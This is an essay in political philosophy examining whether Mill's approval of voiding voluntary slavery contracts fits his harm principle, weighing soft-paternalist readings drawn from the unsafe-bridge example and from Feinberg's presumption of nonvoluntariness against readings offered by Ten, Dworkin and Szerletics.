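# The soft-paternalist reading of Mill's ban on selling oneself into slavery

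## Mill's ban on slavery contracts and the problem it raises

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill defends individual freedom against both the state and public opinion. The book's central rule is that society may not force an adult to do something, or stop him from doing it, merely for his own good. Near the end, however, Mill seems to break this rule by approving of courts that treat an agreement to sell oneself into slavery as void, even if it was made freely.

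Philosophers disagree about whether Mill's approval of the ban fits the rule. On the soft-paternalist reading, it fits because courts have good reason to doubt whether anyone truly consents to slavery. A court that refuses to enforce the contract would then be protecting what the seller really wants rather than overruling him.

### The harm principle

Mill argues in the first chapter of *On Liberty* that preventing harm to others is the only purpose for which anyone may rightfully use power over a member of a civilised community against that person's will. The person's own good, whether physical or moral, "is not a sufficient warrant". Later writers call this the harm principle. It applies to both legal penalties and "the moral coercion of public opinion", but it leaves everyone free to argue with a person, plead with him or try to persuade him.

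Mill applies the rule only to people "in the maturity of their faculties", so parents may still restrain a child. He also exempts whole societies that he considers backward, where he thinks despotism is legitimate if it improves the people. That exemption doesn't affect the slavery contract, which he discusses as a matter for countries like his own.

Mill presents all this as "one very simple principle". The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, replied that it is neither one nor very simple, because it makes at least two claims: that preventing harm to others can justify coercion, and that a person's own good never can.

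Mill does not think that harm to others always justifies interference. For example, someone who wins a competitive examination leaves the losers worse off, but Mill thinks society is right to allow it. David Brink, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, takes Mill's considered view to be that harm to others is always a reason to regulate conduct, but that other reasons can outweigh it. Mill allows no such weighing when the reason for interfering is a person's own good. In whatever merely concerns himself, a person's independence is "of right, absolute". The slavery contract is a problem for this absolute claim.

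Mill counts conduct as self-regarding if it directly affects only the person who engages in it, or if it affects others "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". A sale can therefore count as self-regarding for the seller even though it also involves a buyer. Mill's view resembles the old legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that what a person consents to does him no wrong. For example, a customer who knowingly buys a rickety ladder has no complaint against the shopkeeper when he falls off it. The political theorist Frank Lovett, in a chapter of *Mill's On Liberty* (2009), edited by Ten, argues that Mill needs some version of this maxim. Without it, the harm principle would give the state a reason to restrict any trader whose willing and well-informed customers come to harm, which Mill does not want.

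### Hard and soft paternalism

Paternalism is interference with a person's liberty for that person's own good. Dworkin's later entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Paternalism* (2002), gives three conditions: someone limits another person's liberty or autonomy, does so without that person's consent, and does so only because he believes it will make the person better off or serve the person's interests or values.

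Hard paternalism is the view that the state may protect a competent adult even from the results of his fully voluntary choices. For example, a hard paternalist can approve of fining a motorcyclist for breaking a helmet law, even if the rider understands the accident figures and still prefers to ride without a helmet.

Soft paternalism is the view that others may prevent self-harming conduct only when it is substantially nonvoluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Suppose a walker is about to eat poisonous berries that he has mistaken for bilberries. A soft paternalist would knock them out of his hand and tell him what they are. If the walker is in his right mind, knows the facts and still wants to eat the berries, the soft paternalist must let him.

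Some philosophers doubt that this counts as paternalism, since the walker never wanted to be poisoned. It is easier to reconcile with Mill's view than the helmet law. The harm principle restricts only power used against a person's will, and Mill himself allows a bystander to seize a man who is about to step onto a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. Lovett thinks that Mill mainly opposed hard paternalism and that Mill's position on soft paternalism is less clear.

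### The slavery passage

Mill discusses slavery contracts in the fifth and last chapter of *On Liberty*, where he applies his principles to particular cases. He starts with contracts in general. If adults may run their own affairs, they may also settle their joint affairs by agreement. Because people change their minds, these agreements need to be binding, and as a general rule people should keep them. But Mill observes that the laws of probably every country make exceptions. Courts do not hold people to agreements that violate the rights of third parties, and they sometimes release a person from an agreement simply because it harms him. Mill's extreme example of a harmful agreement is one to become a slave.

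Mill starts by noting that in England and most other civilised countries an agreement to sell oneself into slavery would be "null and void; neither enforced by law nor by opinion". The law will not enforce a void contract, but making one is not a crime. Dworkin's encyclopedia entry mentions gambling debts as another agreement that courts may refuse to enforce. If they do, friends may still bet and the loser may pay, but an unpaid winner cannot sue. In the same way, two people may live as master and servant, on whatever terms they like, for as long as both are willing. But the buyer cannot ask the courts to bring back a seller who leaves, or cite the contract in his defence if he locks the seller up or beats him.

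To justify the rule, Mill begins with the reason for leaving a person alone in ordinary cases, "consideration for his liberty", which he ties closely to the person's good. He argues that a voluntary choice is evidence that the thing chosen is desirable to the chooser, or at least endurable, and that people do best "on the whole" when others let them pursue their good by their own means. Both claims leave room for exceptions, since evidence can mislead and "on the whole" does not mean always.

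Mill argues that selling oneself into slavery differs from other bad bargains because the seller "abdicates his liberty" and gives up all future use of it "beyond that single act". This defeats, in his own case, the purpose of letting him dispose of himself.

Mill adds that a slave's situation has lost the presumption in its favour that his "voluntarily remaining in it" would have supplied. An employee who could resign but doesn't gives fresh evidence every day that the job is at least bearable, whereas a slave's staying is no such evidence because he cannot leave. The only evidence left is his original choice, which grows older every year. Mill concludes that respecting people's freedom does not oblige anyone to leave a man "free not to be free".

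Mill thought these reasons "evidently of far wider application". He accepted that ordinary life constantly requires people to agree to some limit on their freedom, so he did not want to dissolve every binding agreement. He held that people bound to one another in matters that concern no third party should be able to release each other. He also doubted whether any engagement, except those about money or money's worth, should allow no way out at all.

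Mill cites the Prussian philosopher and statesman Wilhelm von Humboldt, who held that contracts for personal services should lapse after a limited time and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage by declaring the wish to do so. Mill found this argument too simple, because spouses build their lives on each other's promises and often have children. Even so, he thought the obligations this creates should make little difference to the legal freedom to leave.

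These remarks are one reason to take the slavery case seriously even though hardly anyone volunteers to be a slave. A woman in Mill's England gave up much of her control over herself and her children when she married. Brink suggests that Mill may have seen her consent as something like a slavery contract, a comparison Mill develops in his later book *The Subjection of Women*.

### Why the passage looks like an exception

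Suppose the seller has no dependants and nobody has deceived or threatened him. The sale then injures no third party. The buyer sets back the seller's interests, but the seller has consented, so under the volenti maxim the buyer does not wrong him. The courts therefore cannot cite harm to others as a reason to refuse enforcement. The obvious remaining reason is the seller's own good, which Mill ruled out in his first chapter.

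Mill uses nearly the same words on both sides of the conflict. In chapter 1 he says a person's own good is not "a sufficient warrant" for using power over him. In chapter 5 he reports, without objecting, that lawmakers sometimes treat injury to oneself as "a sufficient reason" for releasing someone from a contract.

Lovett calls voluntary slavery "an exception to an exception". Mill allows society to regulate conduct that harms others, except when the person harmed has consented, unless he consented to slavery. Brink takes the ban on slavery contracts to show that Mill does not accept a blanket prohibition on paternalism, whatever he says elsewhere. Critics who accuse Mill of inconsistency cite other examples too, but Fuchs (2001), in *Autonomy, slavery, and Mill's critique of paternalism*, calls this one the most notorious.

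Mill might seem able to avoid the problem easily, because the harm principle is about "compulsion and control" and nobody goes to prison over a void contract. Lecture notes on Dworkin's essay from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the question of whether a law about which contracts the courts will uphold involves coercion at all. The point has some force, since refusing to help someone bind himself is milder than punishing him for trying.

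Dworkin nevertheless counts such laws as paternalistic. He lists them apart from laws that carry penalties, but points out that they too can make it difficult or impossible for people to carry out their plans. A man who hopes to raise a large sum for his family by selling himself will find no buyer if buyers cannot rely on the deal. Mill, too, says that the rule limits a person's "power of voluntarily disposing of his own lot in life", and he plainly thinks that such a limit needs a justification. The measure's mildness makes the conflict less severe but does not remove it.

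### What Mill meant, and what would justify the ban

The phrase "soft-paternalist reading" conflates two questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is what Mill meant, and the evidence for that is what he wrote. The second is what would best justify courts in refusing to enforce slavery contracts, and a good argument counts here even if Mill never thought of it. One can consistently hold that Mill reasoned badly about slavery contracts and that courts are right to void them.

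Mill's wording makes the soft-paternalist reading harder to defend as an account of what he meant. He expresses no doubt in the passage about the seller's consent. He refers to the seller's "voluntary choice" and objects to what the seller loses afterwards.

A remark that Dworkin quotes from Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* gives the soft-paternalist reading slightly more support. Mill accepts that individuals are usually the best judges of their own interest, but makes an exception for someone who tries to decide irrevocably now what will be best for him at a distant time. He writes that the presumption in favour of a person's own judgment is legitimate only where that judgment rests on actual, and especially present, experience. A would-be slave has no experience of being a slave, and cannot reverse his decision once he has some. But this casts doubt on how well the seller judges,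 while soft paternalism requires doubt about whether his choice is voluntary, and a person can voluntarily make a bad choice. Other readers take the passage as a point about what the word "freedom" means, or as a rule for securing the most freedom over a whole life.

The three philosophers who have done most to shape this debate differ in how far they address two questions, whether the ban on slavery contracts is justified and what Mill's principle commits him to. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, is the source of the soft-paternalist argument that the law may presume consent to slavery is not voluntary enough. He offers it mainly as a justification for the ban. Dworkin takes up both questions. He reads the passage as Mill's one exception to the ban on paternalism, and he defends the exception as a way of preserving the person's later choices, which does not require doubting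 that person's consent. Richard Arneson is concerned above all with what Mill's principle commits him to. In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson (1980) defends the principle as an absolute ban on paternalism, and describes Dworkin's position as a rejection of it and Feinberg's as "a very severe hedging". If the ban on paternalism is absolute, the slavery passage contradicts it.

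## Mill's unsafe bridge and how far it reaches

Mill expresses no doubt about the would-be slave's consent, so anyone who reads him as a soft paternalist about slavery has to find that doubt elsewhere in his work. The best-known candidate is his example, a few pages earlier in the same chapter of *On Liberty*, of someone about to walk onto an unsafe bridge.

### The bridge

Mill introduces the bridge example while asking how far the authorities may go to prevent accidents. A person is about to cross a bridge "which had been ascertained to be unsafe", and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks a public officer, or anyone else, may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty". He explains that liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the walker "does not desire to fall into the river".

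Mill's justification depends on each detail of the example. Somebody has already established that the bridge is unsafe, so the officer is not acting on a hunch. If he had time to shout, he could warn the walker and leave him to decide. And if the walker had come to drown himself, holding him back would stop him from doing what he desired, so Mill would no longer have his reason for saying that the walker loses no real liberty.

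Feinberg points out in *Harm to Self* (1986) that, for all the officer knows, the walker wants to fall or has some reason to risk it. Feinberg thinks the officer may seize the walker anyway, because most people don't want to run such risks. The officer is therefore acting on a reasonable guess about the walker's wishes, and the walker can correct that guess as soon as they can talk.

Mill then turns to cases where harm is possible but not certain. Suppose the bridge is old and might hold, and a man wants to cross it because his daughter is ill on the other side. Mill says only the man himself can judge whether his motive justifies the risk, so others should warn him but not hold him back.

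Mill's rule does not protect children, people who are delirious, or people too excited or absorbed in something to have "the full use of the reflecting faculty". A warning is not enough for them because they may be unable to use it. Most of these conditions are temporary, and Mill's reason for using force ends when they do.

Mill says that a competent adult should only be warned when there is a danger of harm, but he does not say what the officer should do if the bridge is certain to collapse and the walker, having heard this, still wants to cross. The question bears on slavery because a man who sells himself is certain to lose his liberty, whether or not he ends up miserable. Mill's only reason for allowing the officer to seize the walker was that the walker did not desire to fall. That reason does not apply to someone who does, though one could argue that Mill would still allow force against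 a person who insists on certain harm. Feinberg takes Mill to mean that a fully warned walker may go ahead, as does the political theorist Raphael Cohen-Almagor in *Between Autonomy and State Regulation* (2012).

### Labels, registers and witnesses

Mill applies the same reasoning to the sale of poisons. The law may require a warning label on a dangerous drug, because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that the drug is poisonous. The label gives him the warning that the officer at the bridge had no time to give, and he remains free to buy the drug.

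Mill objects, however, to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because this would make poisons expensive for everyone, and sometimes impossible to get, for their many innocent uses. He prefers what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham called "preappointed evidence", which is evidence created in advance in case a dispute or a crime follows. The seller might have to record in a register the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, and the exact quality and quantity of the poison. He might also have to ask why the buyer wanted it and record the answer. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might require a third person to be present.

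The register is meant to catch poisoners rather than protect buyers from themselves. It is still a useful model because the seller only records the buyer's purpose and nobody has to approve it.

Mill takes the idea of preappointed evidence from the law of contract. He thinks it "usual and right" for the law to demand signatures, witnesses and similar formalities before enforcing an agreement. They help to prove later that the parties made the contract and that nothing about the circumstances made it invalid. For example, a witness to the signing could tell a court whether anyone had physically threatened the seller. Mill adds that such formalities put great obstacles in the way of contracts that would be invalid if the truth about them came out.

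These measures are the closest thing in *On Liberty* to consent screening, a procedure that tests whether a choice is informed, competent and uncoerced before it takes effect. Mill's measures give people the relevant facts and create a record of what happened, but they don't allow an official to turn someone away for choosing foolishly.

Mill also gives a reason to distrust more demanding procedures. He argues that taxing alcohol purely to make it harder to get differs "only in degree" from banning it. By the same reasoning, a screening procedure so long or expensive that no one could complete it would amount to a ban.

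Mill's discussion of gambling houses suggests a further safeguard, which is to have someone question the seller while the buyer is out of the room. Mill sees considerable force in the argument that the state may shield people from promoters who profit from their bad choices, so that they choose "on their own prompting", although he does not decide whether this would justify punishing the promoters. A slave buyer has at least as strong an interest in the seller's decision as the owner of a gambling house has in the gambler's.

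### How the slavery contract differs

The walker doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe, and someone who does know could tell him. A man who signs a slavery contract normally knows the most important fact about it, which is that he is giving up his liberty. He may still be mistaken about something else, perhaps because he cannot read and thinks he is agreeing to seven years' service, or because the buyer has lied to him about the work. Philosophers disagree about exactly which mistakes make a choice nonvoluntary, but the bridge example fits this seller well. However, a court could help him without a special rule about slavery, since it can refuse to enforce other contracts obtained by fraud.

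The two cases also differ in urgency. The officer has a second or two, while a slavery contract could wait for months. However, a court may first hear of a contract when the buyer tries to enforce it, long after the time for a warning has passed. This is a good reason to require warnings and witnesses in advance, as Mill does for contracts generally, and to refuse to enforce any agreement made without them. It does not explain why a court should also refuse to enforce an agreement made with every precaution.

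The officer need only hold the walker long enough to explain that the bridge is unsafe, whereas the law's refusal to enforce a slavery contract has no end date. This refusal is milder than seizing someone, but if the only justification for a restriction is that the person doesn't know what he is doing, that justification ends once he does know, however mild the restriction is.

The most important difference is what happens to someone who persists. If the walker still wants to cross after hearing about the bridge, the officer should let him go. A seller might read the contract with his own lawyer, think about it for a year, talk to people who have escaped from slavery, and still want to sign. Under the rule Mill approves, the courts will treat his contract like one signed by a drunk man, and Mill suggests no exception for him.

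Mill also relies on different ideas of liberty in the two passages. In the bridge passage, liberty means doing what one desires, so seizing the walker takes none of it away, because he doesn't desire to fall. The would-be slave desires the sale, so by this definition the law limits his liberty. In the slavery passage, Mill treats liberty as something a person keeps and uses over a lifetime and can lose by a single act, which gives him a reason to object to the sale even if the seller wants it.

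### What Mill wrote about the seller's consent

Mill uses "voluntary" or "voluntarily" four times in his short argument about slavery. The most telling use is where he says that the law limits the seller's power of "voluntarily disposing" of his own lot. If Mill had thought the seller was not choosing voluntarily, he would have had no reason to describe the rule as a limit on that power.

Mill could also have put slavery contracts in a more suitable category. When he discusses formalities, he mentions contracts made in circumstances that would destroy their validity. But he introduces slavery as an example of an agreement from which the law releases people because it is "injurious to themselves", without mentioning the bridge.

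Feinberg built the soft-paternalist argument for the ban, but in *Harm to Self* he says that the most natural interpretation of Mill's argument is as an appeal to the person's own long-run good, and in particular to his overall freedom. He calls Mill's solution "paternalistic in spirit".

Cohen-Almagor disagrees. He thinks Mill "implicitly assumed" that anyone who decides to become a slave is not rational enough to take full responsibility for his future life, and that the state may free him because he did not realise how absolute the arrangement would be. This would make the slavery contract similar to the case of the unsafe bridge. But Cohen-Almagor cites no sentence in which Mill says this, and an unstated assumption is weak evidence against what Mill did write.

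Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* contains better evidence for a soft-paternalist reading. He remarks there that people may enter lifelong engagements at an early age and "without any real knowledge of what they undertook", so their agreement shows almost nothing about whether the arrangement is good for them. He thinks the law should refuse to back such an engagement if the person cannot competently judge what it involves. If the law does back one, it should take every possible precaution to ensure that the parties acted with foresight and deliberation. Even then, it should release a person who can make a good enough case to an impartial authority.

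Here Mill does doubt how well people understand what they are agreeing to, and he asks for something like consent screening. But his main example is marriage rather than slavery. He also wants a way out even for people who went through all the precautions, so his objection to irrevocable engagements cannot rest only on doubts about whether people understand them when they agree.

Mill's treatment of other unusual choices counts against the soft-paternalist reading. He regarded Mormon polygamy as a direct violation of the principle of liberty, because it subordinated the wives without placing equal obligations on the husband. But he opposed interfering with it, since the women entered these marriages voluntarily and many preferred being one of several wives to being unmarried. These women had grown up with strong customs and had few alternatives. If Mill accepted their consent, it is hard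 to see why he would have assumed that no one could consent to slavery.

Mill was also wary of treating odd behaviour as a sign of incapacity. In the third chapter of *On Liberty* he complains that a person who does "what nobody does" risks a legal inquiry into his sanity and the loss of his property. Almost nobody sells himself into slavery, but a court that inferred from this alone that a seller was incompetent would be making the kind of inference Mill feared.

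### Ten's interpretation

The philosopher C. L. Ten, who edited the volume containing Lovett's chapter, accepts that Mill was generally a soft paternalist but explains the slavery contract differently. He makes this argument in a chapter of his book *Mill on Liberty* (1980), available online as The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*. "Weak" is an older name for "soft".

Ten distinguishes between how a person reaches a decision and what follows from it. A soft paternalist thinks bad consequences justify interference only if the decision also has some defect, such as ignorance, loss of control or undue influence from others. Ten observes that Mill's exceptions for children, the delirious and the unsuspecting walker all involve both a defective decision and a bad result. Where the decision is sound, Mill leaves people alone even if they are taking grave risks. This is good evidence that Mill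 was a soft paternalist about the bridge and cases like it.

Ten also considers a walker who is angry at being seized. His anger does not show that the officer acted wrongly, because the officer did not know he would object. But now that the officer knows, it would be wrong to interfere again.

Ten discusses the slavery contract without looking for a defect in the seller's decision. He says that the passage calls Mill's rejection of hard paternalism into question and that Mill's argument is unclear. Mill lets people give up some freedom whenever they make a contract, and nothing he says would stop them from exchanging freedom for money or comfort. Ten concludes that slavery is different because the slave gives up his freedom completely and permanently.

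Ten then suggests a way to make Mill consistent. Suppose a man sells himself willingly but comes to hate his life after a few years. His health is failing and he refuses to work. If the slaveholder can use the law to force him back, the law is helping one person harm another who no longer consents. Ten thinks Mill may have regarded this as harm to others, in which case refusing to enforce the contract would not be paternalistic.

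Ten admits that this is not a clear case of harm to others, since the slave once agreed to it. The law therefore has to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of interfering, but he thinks the harm to an unwilling slave is grave enough to justify it. He would still enforce a "slavery" contract that came up for renewal at frequent intervals and limited what the master could demand without the slave's present consent. He also points out that his argument would not forbid someone from willingly remaining another person's slave for life.

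Ten's argument needs only one person, who agreed to be a slave and has since changed his mind. Ten avoids saying that the unhappy slave is a different person from the man who signed. The legal scholar Donald Regan had defended motorcycle helmet laws in roughly that way, arguing that a rider who changes his attitude to risk after a crash is, in the relevant respect, a new person whom the earlier rider has harmed. Ten replies that a rider who dies instantly leaves no later self to be harmed, so Regan's argument would justify preventing injuries but not deaths.

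This proposal fits Mill's broader views better than the suggestion that the seller was confused. It explains why Mill cares whether a person remains in his situation voluntarily, and why he wants most engagements to allow a way out. It is less convincing as an account of the passage itself, because Mill lists contracts that violate the rights of third parties separately from contracts that injure the people who make them, and he puts slavery in the second group. Ten also has to explain why the seller's original agreement does not settle the question, since binding contracts are meant to hold people to them after they change their minds. His answer depends on how severe slavery is, not on whether the seller understood what he was signing.

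### The challenge to the orthodox view

In *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*, a recent article in the *Revue d'études benthamiennes*, Antal Szerletics questions what he calls the orthodox view, that Mill opposed paternalism except towards people who could not decide for themselves. Szerletics agrees that the bridge example supports this view, but he thinks many scholars may have given Mill a more consistent position than Mill held. He borrows the phrase "mythology of coherence" from the historian Quentin Skinner, who warned against it in the study of classic writers.

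Szerletics describes two lines of attack on the orthodox view, one of which is that Mill sometimes accepted hard paternalism, with the slavery contract as a "puzzling" example. Defenders of the orthodox view can disregard the passage or, like Cohen-Almagor, reinterpret it as soft paternalism. Szerletics thinks the orthodox view becomes almost impossible to maintain if one considers all of Mill's work, including the *Principles*.

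The economist Ramzi Mabsout (2021), in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalist*, also lists the bridge and the slavery contract as separate limits on Mill's principle. The bridge concerns people who don't know what their actions will lead to, while slavery belongs with irreversible acts that destroy a person's future freedom. Mabsout uses "soft paternalism" as many economists do, for measures such as warnings that steer people while restricting their freedom of choice little or not at all. So despite his title, he is not claiming that Mill doubted the seller's consent.

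Szerletics pursues the second line of attack, arguing that Mill did not think a person's incapacity gave others unlimited power over him. Much of his evidence concerns mental illness. In an 1858 newspaper article, Mill complained that people confined in madhouses could not get a hearing, because others took even their sober statements and protests against injustice as further signs of delusion. Szerletics infers that Mill would have asked whether a person could make the decision in question, rather than rely on a label such as "lunatic". He acknowledges that this is partly speculation, since Mill wrote little about mental capacity.

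If Szerletics is right, the soft-paternalist reading of the slavery passage faces a further difficulty. An official who already believes that nobody in his right mind would become a slave can treat everything the seller says in his own defence as proof of confusion. Mill objected to this reasoning even when it was applied to patients who had some diagnosis, and the only evidence against a would-be slave might be his choice to sell himself.

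### Delay or permanent refusal

Mill's bridge example supports delay and inquiry. A court following it could require a plain statement of what the seller would lose, independent witnesses, a private interview and a long waiting period before enforcing a slavery contract. These steps would protect a seller who was mistaken, frightened or temporarily out of his mind.

The bridge example does not support a permanent ban on anyone selling himself into slavery. Mill asks only that the man at the risky bridge be told of the danger, not that he know what drowning is like. One could argue that no warning about slavery is ever adequate, because no description can convey what it is like to be owned. The seller would then always be like a walker whom nobody has had time to warn. There is some truth in this, and Mill's remarks about lifelong engagements show that he recognized it. But if people could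 consent only to what they had already experienced, no one could validly agree to a first major operation or enlist for a first war.

The bridge example supports a permanent ban only if no seller could give good enough evidence of his consent, or if the risk of wrongly accepting a seller's consent is too great to take. The example establishes neither. The officer's guess about the walker was reasonable because he had no time to check it, and he has to give it up once the walker tells him that he knows the bridge is unsafe and wants to cross.

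## Joel Feinberg: presuming that no one truly consents to slavery

Feinberg bases his argument for a permanent ban on slavery contracts on the risk of error. He thinks some people could truly consent to slavery, but that the law may presume no one does, because there is no reliable way to tell who truly consents and a mistake would be so terrible.

Feinberg worked on the problem for about fifteen years. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), he called it "preposterous" to treat the state as a permanent guardian of adults, and said that adults treated as children would in time become like children. But he saw that many familiar laws seem to rest on this idea. *Social Philosophy* (1973), which reprints part of the article, gives several examples. A man who maims someone cannot use the victim's consent as a defence, courts will not recognise a contract to become a slave, and patients cannot buy certain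 drugs without a prescription. If the reason for these laws is that such things are bad for people whether they know it or not, the same reason would justify banning whisky, cigarettes and fried food.

Feinberg's solution was to ask whether a harmful choice is voluntary instead of whether it is wise. He developed this idea most fully in *Harm to Self*, the third volume of his study of the moral limits of the criminal law. In *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005), the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau calls the book the most thorough critique of paternalism by any liberal philosopher, although he is less sure than he once was that it succeeds.

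### Whose choice it is

Feinberg imagines a normally calm man who has been experimenting with hard drugs and suddenly seizes a butcher's knife to cut his own throat. Bystanders may stop him, because what he does in his frenzy is not his "real choice". More generally, Feinberg thinks a choice produced by delusion or ignorance is as foreign to a person as one somebody else makes for him, so protecting him from it resembles protecting him from another person.

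A slavery contract involves two people, and in two-party cases soft paternalism very closely resembles the harm principle. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg describes a man, B, who is drunk and badly informed when he agrees to a dangerous proposal from A. B has not really consented, so the volenti maxim does not protect A, who would wrong B by going ahead. The harm principle and soft paternalism both allow the state to stop A until B is sober. If B learns all the facts and agrees again the next morning, sober, neither principle gives a reason to keep stopping A. Only a hard paternalist could still object for B's sake.

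This lets Feinberg defend the ban without making an exception to the harm principle. If people who sign slavery contracts do not truly consent, a buyer who holds them to the contract is harming someone else in Mill's sense. The ban is also mild enough to fit Feinberg's view that doubts about consent can justify the state in invalidating a contract or refusing an application, but never in punishing the person whose consent is in doubt. The argument works only if there is good reason to believe that sellers don't consent.

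### What makes a choice less voluntary

Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree and lists five kinds of factors that reduce it. The chooser may be incompetent, as infants and people with severe delusions are. He may be coerced, which for Feinberg can include pressure from a natural danger or a hard bargainer as well as from a gunman. Someone may have manipulated him, for example by hypnosis. He may be ignorant of the facts or the likely consequences. Or temporary circumstances may be distorting his judgment, such as exhaustion, rage, depression, drunkenness, pain or lack of time.

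A would-be slave could suffer from any of these. He might believe that God has ordered the sale, owe money to a violent lender, expect to be able to buy his freedom back, or sign on the night of his wife's funeral.

Hardly any choice is free of every such defect, and Feinberg does not think a voluntary choice needs to be. Someone with a headache can voluntarily take an aspirin. A gambler who loses was mistaken about how his bet would turn out, but he still gambled voluntarily. Feinberg also borrows Aristotle's distinction between choosing in ignorance and choosing because of ignorance. If a man selling himself does not know the name of his future owner's town but would have signed anyway, he did not choose because of his ignorance.

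Feinberg distinguishes unreasonable choices from irrational ones, which are made by people too impaired to know what they are doing. Competent people often make unreasonable choices. Feinberg thinks it unreasonable to smoke or to drive without a seat belt, but he accepts that these choices are people's own to make. Some people also sincerely prefer a short and exciting life to a long and careful one. A court that follows Feinberg therefore cannot reject a slavery contract just because it is a terrible bargain.

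It is harder to say whether poverty makes consent involuntary. Feinberg discusses a prisoner who has served nine years of a fifty-year sentence and can have it cut to ten if he spends twelve months as a subject in a dangerous medical experiment. Compared with a free man, he has little choice. But if one takes his imprisonment as given, and nobody has drugged, threatened or misled him, his agreement may be voluntary. Feinberg thinks the right comparison depends on why one is asking. Courts deciding whether a document is legally valid normally compare the signer's situation with ordinary, unrestricted life. By that standard, a slavery contract that a starving man signs in return for food is suspect, however calmly he thought about it.

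### The sliding standard

In a 1971 article, Feinberg used a single, very demanding standard of full voluntariness. He compared it to what Aristotle called "deliberate choice", a decision reached by deliberating with enough time, good information and a clear head. He gave up this standard in *Harm to Self*, where he calls the article "much criticized". Few choices meet the standard, so a soft paternalist who used it could interfere almost as often as a hard paternalist. For instance, someone who goes climbing on a whim has not deliberated, but that alone is no reason to stop him.

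Feinberg counts a choice as "voluntary enough" if it is as voluntary as its dangers require, so the standard rises with the severity and probability of the harm. If a man puts cherry jam on his toast believing it is strawberry, his act is thoroughly nonvoluntary, but nobody needs to stop him. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, an onlooker must step in and find out whether he knows what it is. A drunk about to jump into a shallow, icy pond deserves a warning, but if the water is a stream deep enough to drown in, someone should hold him back and question him. Feinberg would also require a choice to be more voluntary when the chance of serious injury is 50 per cent than when it is 20 per cent.

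The standard also rises if the harm is irrevocable, because nobody can later correct a mistake about whether the person chose it. Feinberg's example is a man who wants to start taking heroin and wrongly believes he can stay on a small, steady dose for life. His choice is not voluntary enough because he doesn't understand the risk. Even after someone corrects him, he may know the danger only as a fact he could repeat in an exam. Feinberg suggests he might talk to advanced addicts or to people who have tried to quit. If he comes to appreciate the danger fully and still wants the drug, Feinberg counts his choice as voluntary even by the higher standard.

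Feinberg denies that this is hard paternalism in disguise, even though the amount of harm helps to determine how freely people may act. He replies that soft paternalists aim to stop people from suffering harms they haven't chosen to suffer or to risk, rather than to prevent nonvoluntary behaviour in general, so it makes sense to check more carefully when a mistake would be worse.

He also refuses to raise the standard merely because a person's goal seems not to be worth the danger, since this would replace the person's values with the court's. The case is different if the person does not know of a safer way to reach the same goal. Suppose a father wants to sell himself to pay for his daughter's operation, unaware that a hospital would perform it for free. His choice is less voluntary than it first appeared, and somebody should tell him about the hospital. If he then had some other reason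 to go ahead, his earlier ignorance would no longer make his choice less voluntary.

### The presumption of nonvoluntariness

The sliding standard sets how voluntary a choice must be, but not what an official should assume about a stranger whose state of mind he knows nothing about. On that question, Feinberg returns to Mill's bridge, where the officer could reasonably guess that the walker was making a mistake.

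Feinberg extends this reasoning to John Doe, an imaginary man who is about to chop off his own hand with an axe. A policeman may stop him by force because hardly anyone in his right mind would do such a thing. This is a presumption of nonvoluntariness, and in Doe's case it is rebuttable. If a tribunal finds that he is calm, competent and uncoerced, and still wants to do it, it must let him, even if his reason is bad. Its task is to find out whether the choice is really his. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg says that even a bad reason can help persuade the tribunal if it makes a mysterious act more intelligible.

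On Feinberg's account, the fact that people seldom choose something voluntarily justifies stopping someone to check, with extra care, whether his choice is voluntary. Rarity alone does not mean that his choice must be more voluntary than usual. Only the seriousness, likelihood and permanence of the harm can raise that standard.

Feinberg became more cautious about the presumption between 1971 and 1986. In the early version, Doe had to prove he was fit to decide, although Feinberg immediately wondered whether this was too great a burden. In the later book he says that the presumption implies nothing about who must prove what, and that making Doe prove his own sanity would be "a dubious compliment" to his autonomy. He prefers that the tribunal investigate the facts itself.

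Feinberg also came to apply the presumption to fewer cases. In 1971 he wrote that the law must always presume a desire for suicide to be nonvoluntary until someone shows otherwise. By 1986 he thought people's reasons for suicide vary so much that the intention alone probably doesn't entitle us to presume anything. Officials may still check whether the choice is voluntary, but because death is grave and final, not because suicide is probably nonvoluntary. The remaining clear cases are a few kinds of self-mutilation that psychiatrists associate with psychosis, such as self-blinding, and everyday blunders like unknowingly putting arsenic on one's eggs.

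Feinberg refers to a "strong general presumption" that consent to slavery is nonvoluntary, but he offers no statistics about slavery contracts. He observes that slaveholders have almost always obtained slaves by capture, abduction or trickery. But most of those slaves never agreed to anything, so we can infer little from their history about the rare person who visits a lawyer and asks to become a slave. That person's motives might be as varied as those of people who consider suicide. Feinberg can still defend strict tests of voluntariness, because slavery is grave and permanent enough to justify them. But the presumption has weaker support here than in Mill's example of the unsafe bridge.

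### Why the state may refuse every contract

Feinberg applies these ideas to slavery near the end of his discussion of personal sovereignty in *Harm to Self*. A slave gives up all his rights and can never get them back, so his agreement must be more voluntary than any other, except perhaps a suicide pact or a request for euthanasia. Meeting this standard is "by no means impossible", but a court would have to test each seller thoroughly, which would be slow and expensive.

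Feinberg does not put much weight on the expense, because very few people would apply and the law could make the buyer pay for the psychiatrists. He worries more that even expensive tests might often be wrong, so that some mentally ill people, for example, would pass them and become slaves. Because the evidence is so uncertain and the presumption so strong, he concludes that the state might be justified in presuming nonvoluntariness "conclusively in every case", without the kind of hearing that John Doe gets about his hand.

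Feinberg knows that this would be unfair to some rational sellers, but he suggests that it is better for, say, a hundred people to be wrongly refused than for one to be wrongly enslaved. This recalls the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Wrongful enslavement is the worse mistake because it leaves the person no way out, whereas someone wrongly refused can still work for the buyer for as long as they both like.

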